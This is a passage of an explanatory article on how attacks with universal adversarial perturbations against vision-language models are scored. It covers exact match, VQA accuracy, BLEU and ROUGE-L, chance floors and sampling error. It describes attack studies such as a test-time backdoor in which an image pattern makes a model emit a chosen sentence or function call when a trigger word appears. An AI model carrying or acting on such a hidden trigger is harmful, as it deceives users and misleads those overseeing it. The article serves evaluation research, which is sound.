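# Measuring universal adversarial perturbations against vision-language question-answering models

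## What a universal perturbation is and what an evaluation compares

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern of pixels that an attacker adds to many pictures to change a machine-learning model's output. Researchers first found such patterns for image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat". They have since turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image with text and answer in text.

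Attacks on VLMs are harder to score than attacks on classifiers. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a VLM's written answer can change its wording and keep its meaning, go wrong in a single word, or have nothing to do with the image. Every score for an attack on a VLM therefore comes from comparing the answer with a reference text, and papers choose different references. Two attacks with the same score may have had quite different effects.

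### From a picture and a question to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 that several of the studies below attack, has a common design, which *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes in some detail. A vision encoder (a version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels) divides the image into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into a long list of numbers. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model, Vicuna 1.5, receives the picture and question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already produced, so a change in the pixels can alter any word of the answer, and one altered token near the start can change the rest.

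Evaluators prefer to remove chance from this process. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, uses greedy decoding in its tests, meaning the model outputs the most probable token at each step. The same picture and question then yield the same answer every time, so an evaluator can attribute any change in the answer to the perturbation.

Evaluations usually use visual question answering (VQA) datasets, which contain images, written questions about them and answers that people gave. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQAv2, which has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on roughly 200,000 photographs, with ten human answers to each question. Goyal and colleagues built it because models could guess answers in the older dataset without using the image. There, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions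 that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. For each question, Goyal and colleagues had crowd workers look for a second, similar picture with a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. Such a picture is hard to find for "What color is the banana?", for example, because pictures of bananas that are not yellow are rare.

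A model that gets no usable information from a picture can still answer "yellow". Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, and it scored 43.01% on their balanced data; a program that always answered "yes" scored 24.04%. An attack that only stops a VLM from using the image will therefore leave a fair share of its answers correct, and probably a larger share today because language models now guess better than those of 2016.

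### One pattern for many inputs

The idea of a universal pattern goes back to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Earlier attacks computed a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single vector v that changes a classifier's label on most natural images:

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most images x

Here x is an image, k(x) is the label that the classifier gives it, and x + v is the image with the pattern added pixel by pixel. Two conditions make the statement precise:

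‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The number ξ caps the size of the pattern, and δ is the largest share of images on which the pattern may fail to change the label. When "Universal adversarial perturbations" measures size as the largest change to any pixel value, it sets ξ to 10, on images whose largest pixel value averages about 250. In tests on six networks, patterns of that size changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network.

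The formula compares the network's label for the perturbed picture with k(x), its label for the clean picture, whether or not k(x) is correct. If a network labels a clean photograph of a wolf "husky" and the perturbed one "wolf", the attack succeeds by this definition.

For a VLM, the answer takes the place of the label:

f(x + v, q) ≠ f(x, q) for most images x

where q is the question and f(x, q) is the clean answer, meaning what the model says about the unperturbed image. Papers on VLMs usually write the cap as ε and give it as a fraction of 255. The budget of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, is ε = 16/255, so each pixel value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 16 steps. Other patterns occupy only patches in the corners or a frame around the edge. For those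 the budget is a width in pixels: p for a patch, b for a border.

Because a VLM has two inputs, "universal" can mean more than it did for classifiers. A perturbation may work across images for a fixed question, which extends the classifier case, or across questions for a fixed image. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case. It computes a separate perturbation for each image and tests whether it spoils the answers to questions the attacker has never seen. The test set has 32 VQAv2 images with 50 questions each. The VLM InstructBLIP scored 78.00 on the clean images. It scored 44.41 when the attack used the test questions to compute the perturbations, and 44.07 when it used 25 random questions unrelated to the image. With a more conventional method, not knowing the test questions weakened the attack by about 12 points.

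A pattern can be universal across both images and questions. Kim and colleagues apply one pattern, VEV-UAP, to different images, questions and tasks, including classification and captioning. An earlier version of their paper called it Doubly-UAP, which can be confusing because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used "doubly universal" to mean universal across images and networks. *LAMP* (2026) studies models that receive several images in one query, where methods designed for a single image are less effective unless the attacker perturbs all the images.

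### Three goals and their references

The formula with "≠" does not specify what the attacker wants in place of the clean answer. Three goals are common, and each needs its own reference.

**Any wrong answer.** In an untargeted attack the attacker only wants the model to stop being right. Kim and colleagues write the condition in two versions, one for data with human answers and one for data without:

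Sim(f(x + v, q), y) < τ

Sim(f(x + v, q), f(x, q)) < τ

Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, y is the human answer, and τ is a threshold. The reference is the human answer in the upper line and the clean answer in the lower line.

When human answers are the reference, papers usually report the model's ordinary VQA score, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Under VEV-UAP, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 80.0 to 0.3 on VQAv2. Always answering "yes" scores about 24%, so the perturbation must have done more than stop the model from using the image; it also steered answers away from easy guesses. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, fell from 78.8 to 42.8, close to the score of the question-only model of 2016. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and test images differ, but a VLM that could no longer use the image could well score about the same.

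With the clean answer as the reference, the same paper reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of answers whose similarity to the clean answer drops below τ. Here a higher number means a stronger attack. The choice of reference also matters for questions the model got wrong before the attack. The attack cannot lower the score on these questions when the reference is the human answers, but it can still succeed on them when the reference is the clean answer, even by changing a wrong answer to a right one.

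The clean answer is also a less reliable baseline when the model samples its words at random. Kim and colleagues queried each model twice with the same unperturbed image and prompt, and compared the two replies. In their classification task, 9.4% of LLaVA-1.5's pairs differed enough to count as a successful attack at τ = 0.9, as did 42.5% of the pairs from another VLM, MiniGPT-4. The 89.9% ASR they report for MiniGPT-4 under attack should be compared with that 42.5%.

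In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output a particular target string whatever the picture shows. The evaluation therefore compares the model's answers with that string, not with human answers or the model's answers to clean images, and a higher match means a stronger attack. An attack can disrupt every answer and still score zero if none of them contains the target string. *VisInject* (2026) measures the two effects separately, using a judge that rates 6,615 pairs of responses on one scale for disruption and another for injection.

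**A chosen answer on a signal.** The attacker may want the target string only when a certain word, the trigger, appears in the question. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe this goal. An ordinary backdoor attack corrupts a model's training data so that a later signal sets off the bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues leave the training data alone and put the backdoor into the image. Their scenario is a pattern stuck onto a robot's camera: most users notice nothing, and then somebody says the trigger. Ideally the pattern meets two conditions for every image and question:

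f(x + v, q) = f(x, q)

f(x + v, q with trigger) = target string

A triggered attack has two references. Without the trigger, the answer about the perturbed image should match the clean answer, and with the trigger it should match the target string. In both cases, higher similarity means a stronger attack. A close match to the clean answer therefore means that an untargeted attack has failed, but when the trigger is absent it means that a triggered attack has met one of its two aims.

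For example, suppose the photograph in the banana question shows a ripe banana, all ten annotators wrote "yellow", and the clean answer is "The banana is yellow."

| Attacker's goal | Question | Reference | An answer that counts as success | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | What color is the banana? | "yellow", or the clean answer | "The banana is blue." | Lower score (or higher ASR) |
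| A chosen answer | What color is the banana? | Target string | The target string | Higher match |
| A chosen answer on a signal, trigger present | The same, with the trigger word | Target string | The target string | Higher match |
| A chosen answer on a signal, trigger absent | What color is the banana? | Clean answer | "The banana is yellow." | Higher similarity |

If the perturbed image makes the model answer the plain question with "The banana is blue.", the untargeted attack succeeds and the other two fail. If the model answers the plain question with the target string, the targeted attack succeeds, but the triggered attack fails because it has revealed itself. If the perturbation removes all the visual information the model could use, and the model still answers "yellow" because bananas usually are, the untargeted attack fails on this question and the triggered attack gets full credit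 for leaving the answer unchanged.

### The design of the AnyDoor study

Lu and colleagues named their method AnyDoor. Most of their experiments attack the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and shorter ones cover the 13-billion version, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. All of these models date from 2023, so the figures are outdated and now useful mainly for understanding the scoring.

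The test questions come from three datasets. VQAv2 contains photographs with human-written questions and answers. SVIT pairs photographs with text generated by GPT-4, and Lu and colleagues selected questions from it that require complex reasoning. The third dataset, which they label DALL-E or DALLE-3, contains images generated from photograph captions, with generated questions and answers. For each setting, they tested the pattern on 200 samples that they had not used to make it.

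Two hundred questions is a small sample for comparing close results. Each question changes the success rate by half a percentage point. The paper's tables give no error bars, but by a standard binomial calculation the 95% margin is about 4 points either way for a success rate near 90% and about 7 points for one near 50%.

When the question contains the trigger, Lu and colleagues report ExactMatch, the share of answers identical to the target string, and Contain, the share that include it anywhere. When it doesn't, they report BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L, which measure how many words and word sequences an answer shares with the model's own clean answer. They call these figures "benign accuracy", which is a little misleading because the clean answer may itself be wrong. If the banana in the photograph were green and the model called it yellow both before and after the attack, the score would be perfect.

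A single row of the main results table might list 89.5 for ExactMatch, 89.5 for Contain, 45.1 for BLEU@4 and 73.1 for ROUGE-L (VQAv2, with a border six pixels wide). The ExactMatch score means that 89.5% of the answers to triggered questions were the target string word for word. The BLEU@4 score compares the answers to untriggered questions with the clean answers. Because the two scores use different inputs and different references, averaging them or subtracting one from the other would produce a meaningless number.

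The pairing of scores with inputs suits LLaVA-1.5, which answers in full sentences. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 tend to answer VQAv2 questions briefly, so for them Lu and colleagues shortened the target string to something like an error code and used ExactMatch in both conditions. The same table therefore has two ExactMatch columns, one comparing outputs with the target string and the other with the clean answer.

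The main table does not report how often the target string appears without the trigger, though Lu and colleagues show one such case among their failures. A stray target string lowers BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L, but so does a harmless rewording of the clean answer. Readers cannot distinguish the two from an average over 200 questions. Because the attack is meant to stay hidden until the trigger is used, the Contain score on untriggered questions would have been more informative.

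## Exact match and other string-matching scores

The simplest way to score an answer is to check whether it is the same text as the reference. Exact match is the share of answers that pass this check:

Exact match = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = rᵢ]

N is the number of test questions, aᵢ is the model's answer to question i, and rᵢ is the reference for that question. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In a targeted attack the reference is the same target string, t, for every question, and evaluators often add Contain, the looser score that Lu and colleagues also report:

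Contain = (1/N) × Σ 1[t appears somewhere in aᵢ]

Every answer that equals the target string also contains it, so Contain can never be lower than exact match on the same answers.

Exact string comparison treats "Yellow", "yellow" and "yellow." as three different answers. Evaluators usually normalise the texts first, removing differences they consider irrelevant. How far they should go depends on the reference. Capital letters and full stops rarely matter in a one-word human answer but can matter a great deal in a target string. Lu and colleagues tried a function call as one of their targets, a line of code that would make another program act. If an evaluator removed all punctuation, a call with a missing bracket would count as a success, although no program could run it. For targets of this kind it seems best to remove only the spaces at either end. Lu and colleagues mention no normalisation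 in their definitions of ExactMatch and Contain.

### VQA accuracy

Human references bring a further difficulty, because people answer the same question differently. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the dataset that VQAv2 later extended. Among the ten answers to each question, they found 2.70 different ones on average. Their score, now usually called VQA accuracy, gives credit according to how many annotators agree with the model:

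accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

Here n is the number of annotators who gave exactly the model's answer. An answer that three or more annotators gave gets full marks, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures of similarity because these often group together words with different meanings, such as "left" and "right". They also rejected scores based on overlapping word sequences because 89.32% of the answers in their dataset were single words.

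*StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the formula for short answers and gives the same reasons. According to the survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Vision-Language Models*, newer benchmarks increasingly test other abilities, such as following a scene over time or acting in an environment. The attack studies discussed here mostly use the older question sets, so their results depend on string matching.

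The VQA dataset's official *Results Format Overview* describes how the evaluation code normalises answers. The code makes all letters lowercase, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't"). It removes full stops except in decimals and replaces most other punctuation with a space. The code keeps apostrophes because "girl's" and "girls" differ in meaning, and colons because they often appear in times of day.

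The official code also differs slightly from the formula. It leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, scores the answer against the other nine, and averages the ten results. Agrawal and colleagues did this to make model scores comparable with human ones. The effect is small but worth knowing (the right-hand column is our arithmetic):

| Annotators who gave the model's answer | min(n/3, 1) | Average over the ten sets of nine |
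|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

If three annotators match the answer, three of the ten sets omit one of them and score 2/3, while the other seven score 1, so the average is 0.90. An answer therefore needs at least four matching annotators for full marks.

Small differences in the scoring code can also change the result. One copy, Hugging Face's *vqa eval*, always normalises the model's answer but cleans the punctuation of the human answers only where the annotators disagreed. If all ten annotators wrote "t-shirt", a model's "t-shirt" would become "t shirt" and fail to match, unless the dataset had already been cleaned. Attack scores from two papers are safer to compare when both used the same code.

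### Strict matching errs in both directions

String matching treats a difference in wording as a difference in meaning, which makes an untargeted attack look stronger than it is. Suppose all ten annotators answered "yellow" to the banana question, and the model gave the same answer for the clean picture. With the perturbation added, the model answers "The banana is yellow." Normalisation removes "the" and the full stop, but "banana is yellow" still differs from "yellow", so the answer scores zero and the evaluator records a successful attack even though the model was right. Plurals cause the same problem. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "dog" where the label is "dogs".

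People also lose marks under exact matching. Agrawal and colleagues scored human answers against those of other people who had seen the same picture. The scores were 95.77% on yes/no questions, 72.67% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, and 21.50% on questions beginning with "why". The researchers suggest that exact matching, which ignores synonyms and plurals, may explain part of the lower agreement. The low score on "why" questions fits that explanation, since two people rarely word a reason identically.

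Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking for short answers, as Kim and colleagues do by ending their classification prompt with "Give an answer using a single word or phrase." But the score then also depends on whether the model follows this instruction, and some models do so better than others. Kim and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 scored only 24.2% on VQAv2 before any attack, and 31.66% on the yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing between "yes" and "no". Lu and colleagues observe that MiniGPT-4 typically gives more detailed responses on this dataset, so many of its replies were probably correct but in the wrong format. Kim and colleagues left the model out of their VQA comparison, which seems right.

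For a targeted attack, the same strictness makes the attack look weaker. If the target string is "Visit our shop today.", the answer "Visit our store today." fails both exact match and Contain, although a user would get the same message. The scores can therefore stay at zero even when the attack comes very close. For their function-call target, Lu and colleagues report ExactMatch and Contain scores of 0.0 on SVIT and on the DALL-E dataset, compared with 46.5 for both on VQAv2. The scores would be zero whether the model answered the questions normally or produced the function call with one wrong character each time. Both outcomes would be failures for code, but a near-copy of a hostile sentence would do much the same harm as a perfect one.

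Contain allows text before or after the target string, so it can overstate an attack's success. For example, the answer "I won't tell you to 'Visit our shop today.'" would count as a success. Very short targets can also match by accident, as "no" does inside "know", unless the evaluator checks for whole words.

ExactMatch and Contain give nearly the same scores in the AnyDoor results. The widest gap is 57.5 for ExactMatch against 61.0 for Contain, a difference of seven answers on 200 test questions. It occurs on VQAv2 with a perturbation spread over the whole image (ε = 32/255, made from 80 samples). The two scores are identical in 27 of the 36 settings in the main results table, and eight of the nine exceptions are on VQAv2. When the perturbation worked, LLaVA-1.5 evidently produced the fixed hostile sentence and then stopped.

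The gap between the Contain and exact-match scores would probably widen with a model that answers the question before producing the target string, or that keeps writing afterwards. A model that writes out its reasoning before its answer could score near 100 on Contain and near zero on exact match. If the evaluator cuts off replies after a fixed number of words, a target string that comes after the cutoff will fail on both scores.

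### Attack success on questions the model first got right

An attack can only spoil an answer that was right to begin with. For this reason some evaluators compute the attack success rate of an untargeted attack only on the questions that the model answered correctly from the clean image:

conditional ASR = (questions right before and wrong under attack) / (questions right before)

An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. A model answers 200 questions twice, once from clean pictures and once from perturbed ones:

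| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 56 | 104 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The conditional ASR is 104/160, or 65%. Counting every wrong answer under attack as a success would give 136/200, or 68%, but that includes 32 questions the model also got wrong without the attack. Accuracy fell from 80% to 32%, which a paper could correctly report as a fall of 48 percentage points or a loss of 60% of the original score.

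The difference is small here because the model was accurate on clean images, but it can be large for a weak model. MiniGPT-4 scored 24.2% on clean VQAv2 images, so counting all wrong answers as successes would give an attack a success rate of about 76% even if it left the images unchanged.

Conditional ASR ignores the eight questions that the model answered correctly only with the perturbation, which the drop in accuracy does take into account. It also uses a different set of questions for each model. A weak model's correct answers are likely to be on easy questions, where an attack may be less likely to succeed, so it is fairer to compare models on the questions that all of them got right. VQA accuracy can give an answer partial credit, such as 0.3 or 0.6, so the evaluator has to decide which scores count as correct. Random word sampling can inflate conditional ASR too, because some of the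 answers counted as correct before the attack were correct by chance.

### Chance floors and the VEV-UAP results

A chance floor is the score that a model can reach without using the picture. In the original VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scored 29.66% overall and 70.81% on the yes/no questions. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) argues that the yes/no score should ideally be around 50%. Only 58.83% of the answers to these questions were "yes", but the score is higher because an answer gets full marks as long as a few annotators gave it. If six annotators say "yes" and four say "no", both answers get full marks, so an attack that turns the model's "yes" into "no" reverses the answer without changing the score.

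Floors differ between types of question, so an overall average can hide most of what an attack did. Zhang and colleagues break their results down by type, here for InstructBLIP under the attack that used 25 random questions:

| Question type | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 94.29 | 73.32 |
| Number | 69.68 | 46.60 |
| Other | 66.98 | 20.15 |

The yes/no score of 73.32 is weak evidence of robustness because it is close to the 70.81 that a program answering "yes" to every question scored on the older dataset. This comparison is rough because VQAv2 has a different balance of answers. The "other" questions are a better guide to how well the model could still use the image, because guessing without the image scores low on them.

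Kim and colleagues tested their universal perturbation, VEV-UAP, on several benchmarks with very different floors. VQAv2 and TextVQA use the graded VQA accuracy described above. ScienceQA is multiple choice. POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and half of the correct answers are "yes". MME also consists of yes/no questions. It adds up points across subtasks, so its scores run well above 100. Each cell below gives the clean score and then the score under attack:

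| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 80.0 → 0.3 | 75.6 → 46.8 | 78.8 → 42.8 |
| TextVQA | 61.3 → 0.6 | 32.5 → 26.3 | 59.9 → 43.8 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 76.0 → 66.3 |
| POPE (random objects) | 88.1 → 51.6 | 88.1 → 69.5 | 84.4 → 55.6 |
| MME | 1521.2 → 10.8 | 1236.7 → 754.5 | 1636.5 → 758.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly everything on four benchmarks, yet it kept more than half of its POPE score. This does not mean that it could still recognise objects. POPE's floor is 50, and the two harder versions of the benchmark both ended at 50.1. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

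(score under attack − floor) / (clean score − floor)

For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, this gives (51.6 − 50) / (88.1 − 50), or about 4%. InstructBLIP keeps about 51% and Qwen2.5-VL about 16% (our arithmetic).

The scores near zero also need explaining, because a model that guessed would do better. Picking options at random on ScienceQA would score well above 0.7%. On MME, each picture comes with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", so a model that always said "yes" would earn 50 points per subtask, or 700 over the 14 subtasks that Kim and colleagues describe (our arithmetic). LLaVA-1.5 scored 10.8. It must either have been wrong almost every time or have stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise.

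The replies support the second explanation. Kim and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 frequently produced repetitive or meaningless phrases under attack. Its POPE score should then have been near zero too, but it wasn't, possibly because of how the scoring program handles replies. Some scripts for yes/no benchmarks count any reply without "no" or "not" as a "yes". Gibberish would then score about 50% on POPE, while a stricter program would give it nothing on MME. Kim and colleagues say only that they used "standard accuracy" for POPE, so this is a guess.

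A score near zero can come from gibberish or from fluent wrong answers, because neither matches the reference. The two carry different risks. A user who asks about a banana and gets the same word forty times knows that something is broken, but might believe "The banana is blue." Qwen2.5-VL's score fell much less than LLaVA-1.5's, but Kim and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL's failures as misreadings of the image, which could well be harder to notice. It would help if papers reported the share of replies that were not valid answers. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a program could count these without judging meaning.

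### Sampling error with 200 questions

Exact match is a proportion, and the usual formula for its margin of error, which gave the rough figure of 4 points for a success rate near 90%, works badly near 0% and 100%. For one setting on the DALL-E dataset Lu and colleagues report a success rate of 100.0, and the usual formula would give a margin of zero, as if 200 successes in a row proved that the attack never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

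[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 200 successes out of 200, the interval runs from 98.1% to 100% (our arithmetic).

The formula is useful for reading AnyDoor's comparisons. On VQAv2, a border six pixels wide scored 89.5 on ExactMatch, and a border nine pixels wide scored 94.0, the highest among the widths tried. These are our calculations from 200 questions each:

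| Border width | Successes | ExactMatch | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 179 of 200 | 89.5% | 84.5% to 93.0% |
| 9 pixels | 188 of 200 | 94.0% | 89.8% to 96.5% |

The intervals overlap, and the gap is nine answers. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a standard test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.10, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two borders were equally effective. This evidence is too weak to rank them with confidence.

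If both borders were tested on the same 200 questions, a paired comparison would be more informative, but it requires the result for each question. If the wider border succeeded wherever the narrower one did and on nine more questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference (p of about 0.004). If the two borders never failed on the same question, the wider one would have succeeded on 21 questions where the narrower one failed, and failed on 12 where the narrower one succeeded, so p would be about 0.16. The published totals fit both cases, but releasing the answers to each question could resolve this.

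More questions also help, but less so if many of them concern the same image. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,600 questions on only 32 images. A perturbation that works badly on one image may fail on many of the 50 questions about that image, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 1,600 separate images. These intervals also leave out the variation from making the perturbation again. Lu and colleagues report a single score for each setting, and a second pattern made in the same way might do better or worse on the same questions.

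## BLEU and ROUGE-L: scoring by overlapping words

Exact match gives an answer zero even if it shares nine out of ten words with the reference. For longer answers, evaluators therefore often count the words and phrases that the answer and the reference have in common. The two usual scores are BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues (2002) devised for machine translation, and ROUGE-L, which is part of a package of scores that Lin (2004) wrote for automatic summaries. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100.

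Suppose the reference is "the man is riding a red bicycle down the street". One model answers "the man is riding a blue bicycle down the street", which gets the colour wrong. Another answers "a man rides a red bike along the road", which is correct. We calculated the scores below for these sentences and their variants ourselves, using lower-case words without punctuation unless stated otherwise.

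### BLEU@4 step by step

The "4" in BLEU@4 is the length of the longest run of consecutive words that the score takes into account. For each length n from 1 to 4, the evaluator lists every run of n words in the answer and works out what share of them also occur in the reference:

pₙ = (n-word runs in the answer that match the reference) / (all n-word runs in the answer)

Clipping limits the credit a run can earn to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, a model could score well by repeating a common word, and some attacks do make models repeat themselves, as Kim and colleagues saw with LLaVA-1.5. Without clipping, an answer that repeats "the" ten times would get a p₁ of 10/10 against the bicycle sentence. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping reduces this to 2/10.

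| Length of run | "... a blue bicycle ..." | "a man rides a red bike ..." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9/10 | 4/9 |
| 2 words | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 words | 5/8 | 0/7 |
| 4 words | 3/7 | 0/6 |

The one wrong word, "blue", spoils only one single-word match, but it spoils four of the seven four-word sequences because it appears in each of those four. The correct paraphrase shares the words "a", "man", "red" and "the" with the reference (the second "a" is clipped), and its only matching two-word sequence is "a red".

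BLEU@4 combines the four fractions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU@4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is needed because the fractions only measure how much of the answer is in the reference, and a very short answer can be entirely in the reference. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* gives the rule as

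BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

where c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference, both in words. If the model stopped after "the man is riding", all four fractions would be 1, but the penalty would bring the score down to 22. Answers longer than the reference need no such penalty, Papineni and colleagues argue, because the extra words already lower the fractions.

For the answer with the wrong colour, c and r are both 10, so the penalty is 1. The product of the fractions is 0.1875 and its fourth root is 0.658, a BLEU@4 of about 66. For the correct paraphrase, two of the fractions are zero, so the product and the score are 0 however many single words match.

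### ROUGE-L step by step

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. For the answer with the wrong colour, the LCS is the whole sentence without "blue", or nine words. For the paraphrase it is "man", "a", "red", "the", or four words. The evaluator divides this length by the length of the reference to get recall, R, and by the length of the answer to get precision, P, and then combines them:

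ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, they count equally. The wrong answer has a recall and a precision of 9/10, so it scores 90. The paraphrase has a recall of 4/10 and a precision of 4/9, so it scores 42.

ROUGE-L gives the paraphrase some credit, but it also gives credit to answers that deserve none. "The banana is on a plate near the window" has nothing to do with a man on a bicycle. It is also nine words long and shares "the", "is", "a" and "the" with the reference in that order, so it scores 42 on ROUGE-L and 0 on BLEU@4, the same as the correct paraphrase. Two unrelated English sentences usually share some small words, so ROUGE-L has a chance floor, as yes/no questions do.

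Lin points out a weakness in ROUGE-L, his own metric. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although its meaning is reversed. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the longest common subsequence can be "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE-L checks who did what to whom.

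### Settings that change the scores

The zero for the paraphrase is a known problem, and evaluators can avoid it with several methods called smoothing. One method replaces a count of zero with a small number such as 0.1. Another adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except p₁.

| Smoothing | Wrong colour | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 0 |
| Replace zero counts with 0.1 | 65.8 | 5.4 |
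| Add 1 to the fractions for runs of two or more words | 70.0 | 18.3 |

Smoothing doesn't correct the ranking, since the wrong answer stays far ahead in every row. But it changes the scores by up to 18 points here, so if a paper doesn't state its smoothing rule, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from a weaker attack or a different smoothing setting. NLTK's *BLEU score implementation*, part of a widely used Python library for language processing, applies no smoothing unless the user chooses a method.

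The evaluator must also choose between averaging the scores of individual answers (sentence level) and pooling the counts of all the answers before scoring (corpus level). Papineni and colleagues defined BLEU at corpus level. They add up the clipped matches over the whole test set and divide by the total number of runs, so a long text has more influence than a short one.

An extreme invented example shows how much sentence-level and corpus-level BLEU can differ. An attack leaves one fifty-word answer unchanged and replaces the middle word in each of nine five-word answers. At sentence level without smoothing, the long answer scores 100 and each short one scores 0, because every run of three or four words in a short answer contains the changed word. The average is 10. Corpus-level BLEU pools the matches from all the answers, and the long answer's matches raise the score to 76. I think the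 average of 10 is the better description for an attack evaluation, because each question is a separate test, though it is harsh on answers that lost one word in five.

Tokenisation, the rule for splitting a text into words, also affects the score. Suppose the reference is "The man is riding a red bicycle down the street." and the answer is the same sentence without the capital and the full stop. If the evaluator splits only at spaces, "The" and "the" count as different words, as do "street." and "street", and the answer scores 76. If the evaluator lowercases the text and removes punctuation, it scores 100. If the evaluator instead treats the full stop as a separate word, the wrong answer with "blue" rises from 66 to 70, because the full stop adds a match.

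In the summarisation contests for which Lin tested the package, ROUGE-L's β was so large that only recall counted. This would be a poor choice for measuring how well a triggered attack stays hidden. If the model gave the clean answer about the bicycle and then added "Visit our shop today.", recall would still be 10/10 and ROUGE-L would be 100, although the added sentence would reveal the attack. With β = 1, ROUGE-L would be 83. BLEU@4 would be 68, two points more than for the answer that only got the colour wrong.

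For texts of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with all the candidate sentences and combines the matches. Many programs can also treat the whole text as one sequence. If the reference is two five-word sentences that share no words, and a model gives them in the opposite order, ROUGE-L is 100 by Lin's method and 50 as a single sequence, while BLEU@4 is 79.

Lu and colleagues cite the original papers for both scores but do not state the smoothing, the tokeniser, the level or the value of β. Comparisons within their tables should be safe, because they presumably scored every row the same way. Their 45 is comparable to a 45 from another paper only if both used the same program with the same options.

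### Answers of fewer than four words

A three-word answer contains no run of four words, so p₄ is 0/0. A program that treats this as zero gives a score of 0 even when the answer is identical to the reference. With "yellow" as both answer and reference, p₁ is 1 and the other three fractions are empty. Smoothing makes the score nonzero but still too low. If the program counts each empty fraction as 0.1, a perfect one-word answer scores about 18 out of 100. NLTK's function has an option that spreads the weight over only the run lengths the answer has, but this is also off by default.

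The fault is harder to notice at corpus level. A three-word answer adds nothing to p₄, whether it is right or wrong, so only the longer answers in the test set affect that part of the score.

Lu and colleagues used exact match in both conditions for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP because these models give brief answers. They kept BLEU@4 for MiniGPT-4, which gives longer replies.

| Model | Perturbation | With trigger: ExactMatch | Without trigger: ExactMatch | Without trigger: BLEU@4 |
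|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Border, 6 pixels | 42.5 | 60.5 | not reported |
| InstructBLIP | Border, 6 pixels | 70.5 | 73.0 | not reported |
| MiniGPT-4 | Corner patches, 40 pixels | 43.0 | not reported | 12.5 |

An exact-match score of 60.5 without the trigger means that BLIP-2 gave the same answer as before to 121 of the 200 test questions and a different one to 79. For InstructBLIP, 54 answers changed. MiniGPT-4's much lower score of 12.5 does not show that the attack disturbed it far more than BLIP-2. A long reply can lose most of its four-word runs when a few words change near the start and in the middle, while a "yes" can stay "yes" by luck. The 12.5 and the 60.5 also come from different perturbations. Lu and colleagues conclude that MiniGPT-4 "presents unique challenges for preserving benign accuracy", which may be true, but part of the challenge could come from the score.

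Length goes on affecting BLEU@4 above four words. Here one word in the middle of the answer is different and everything else is the same:

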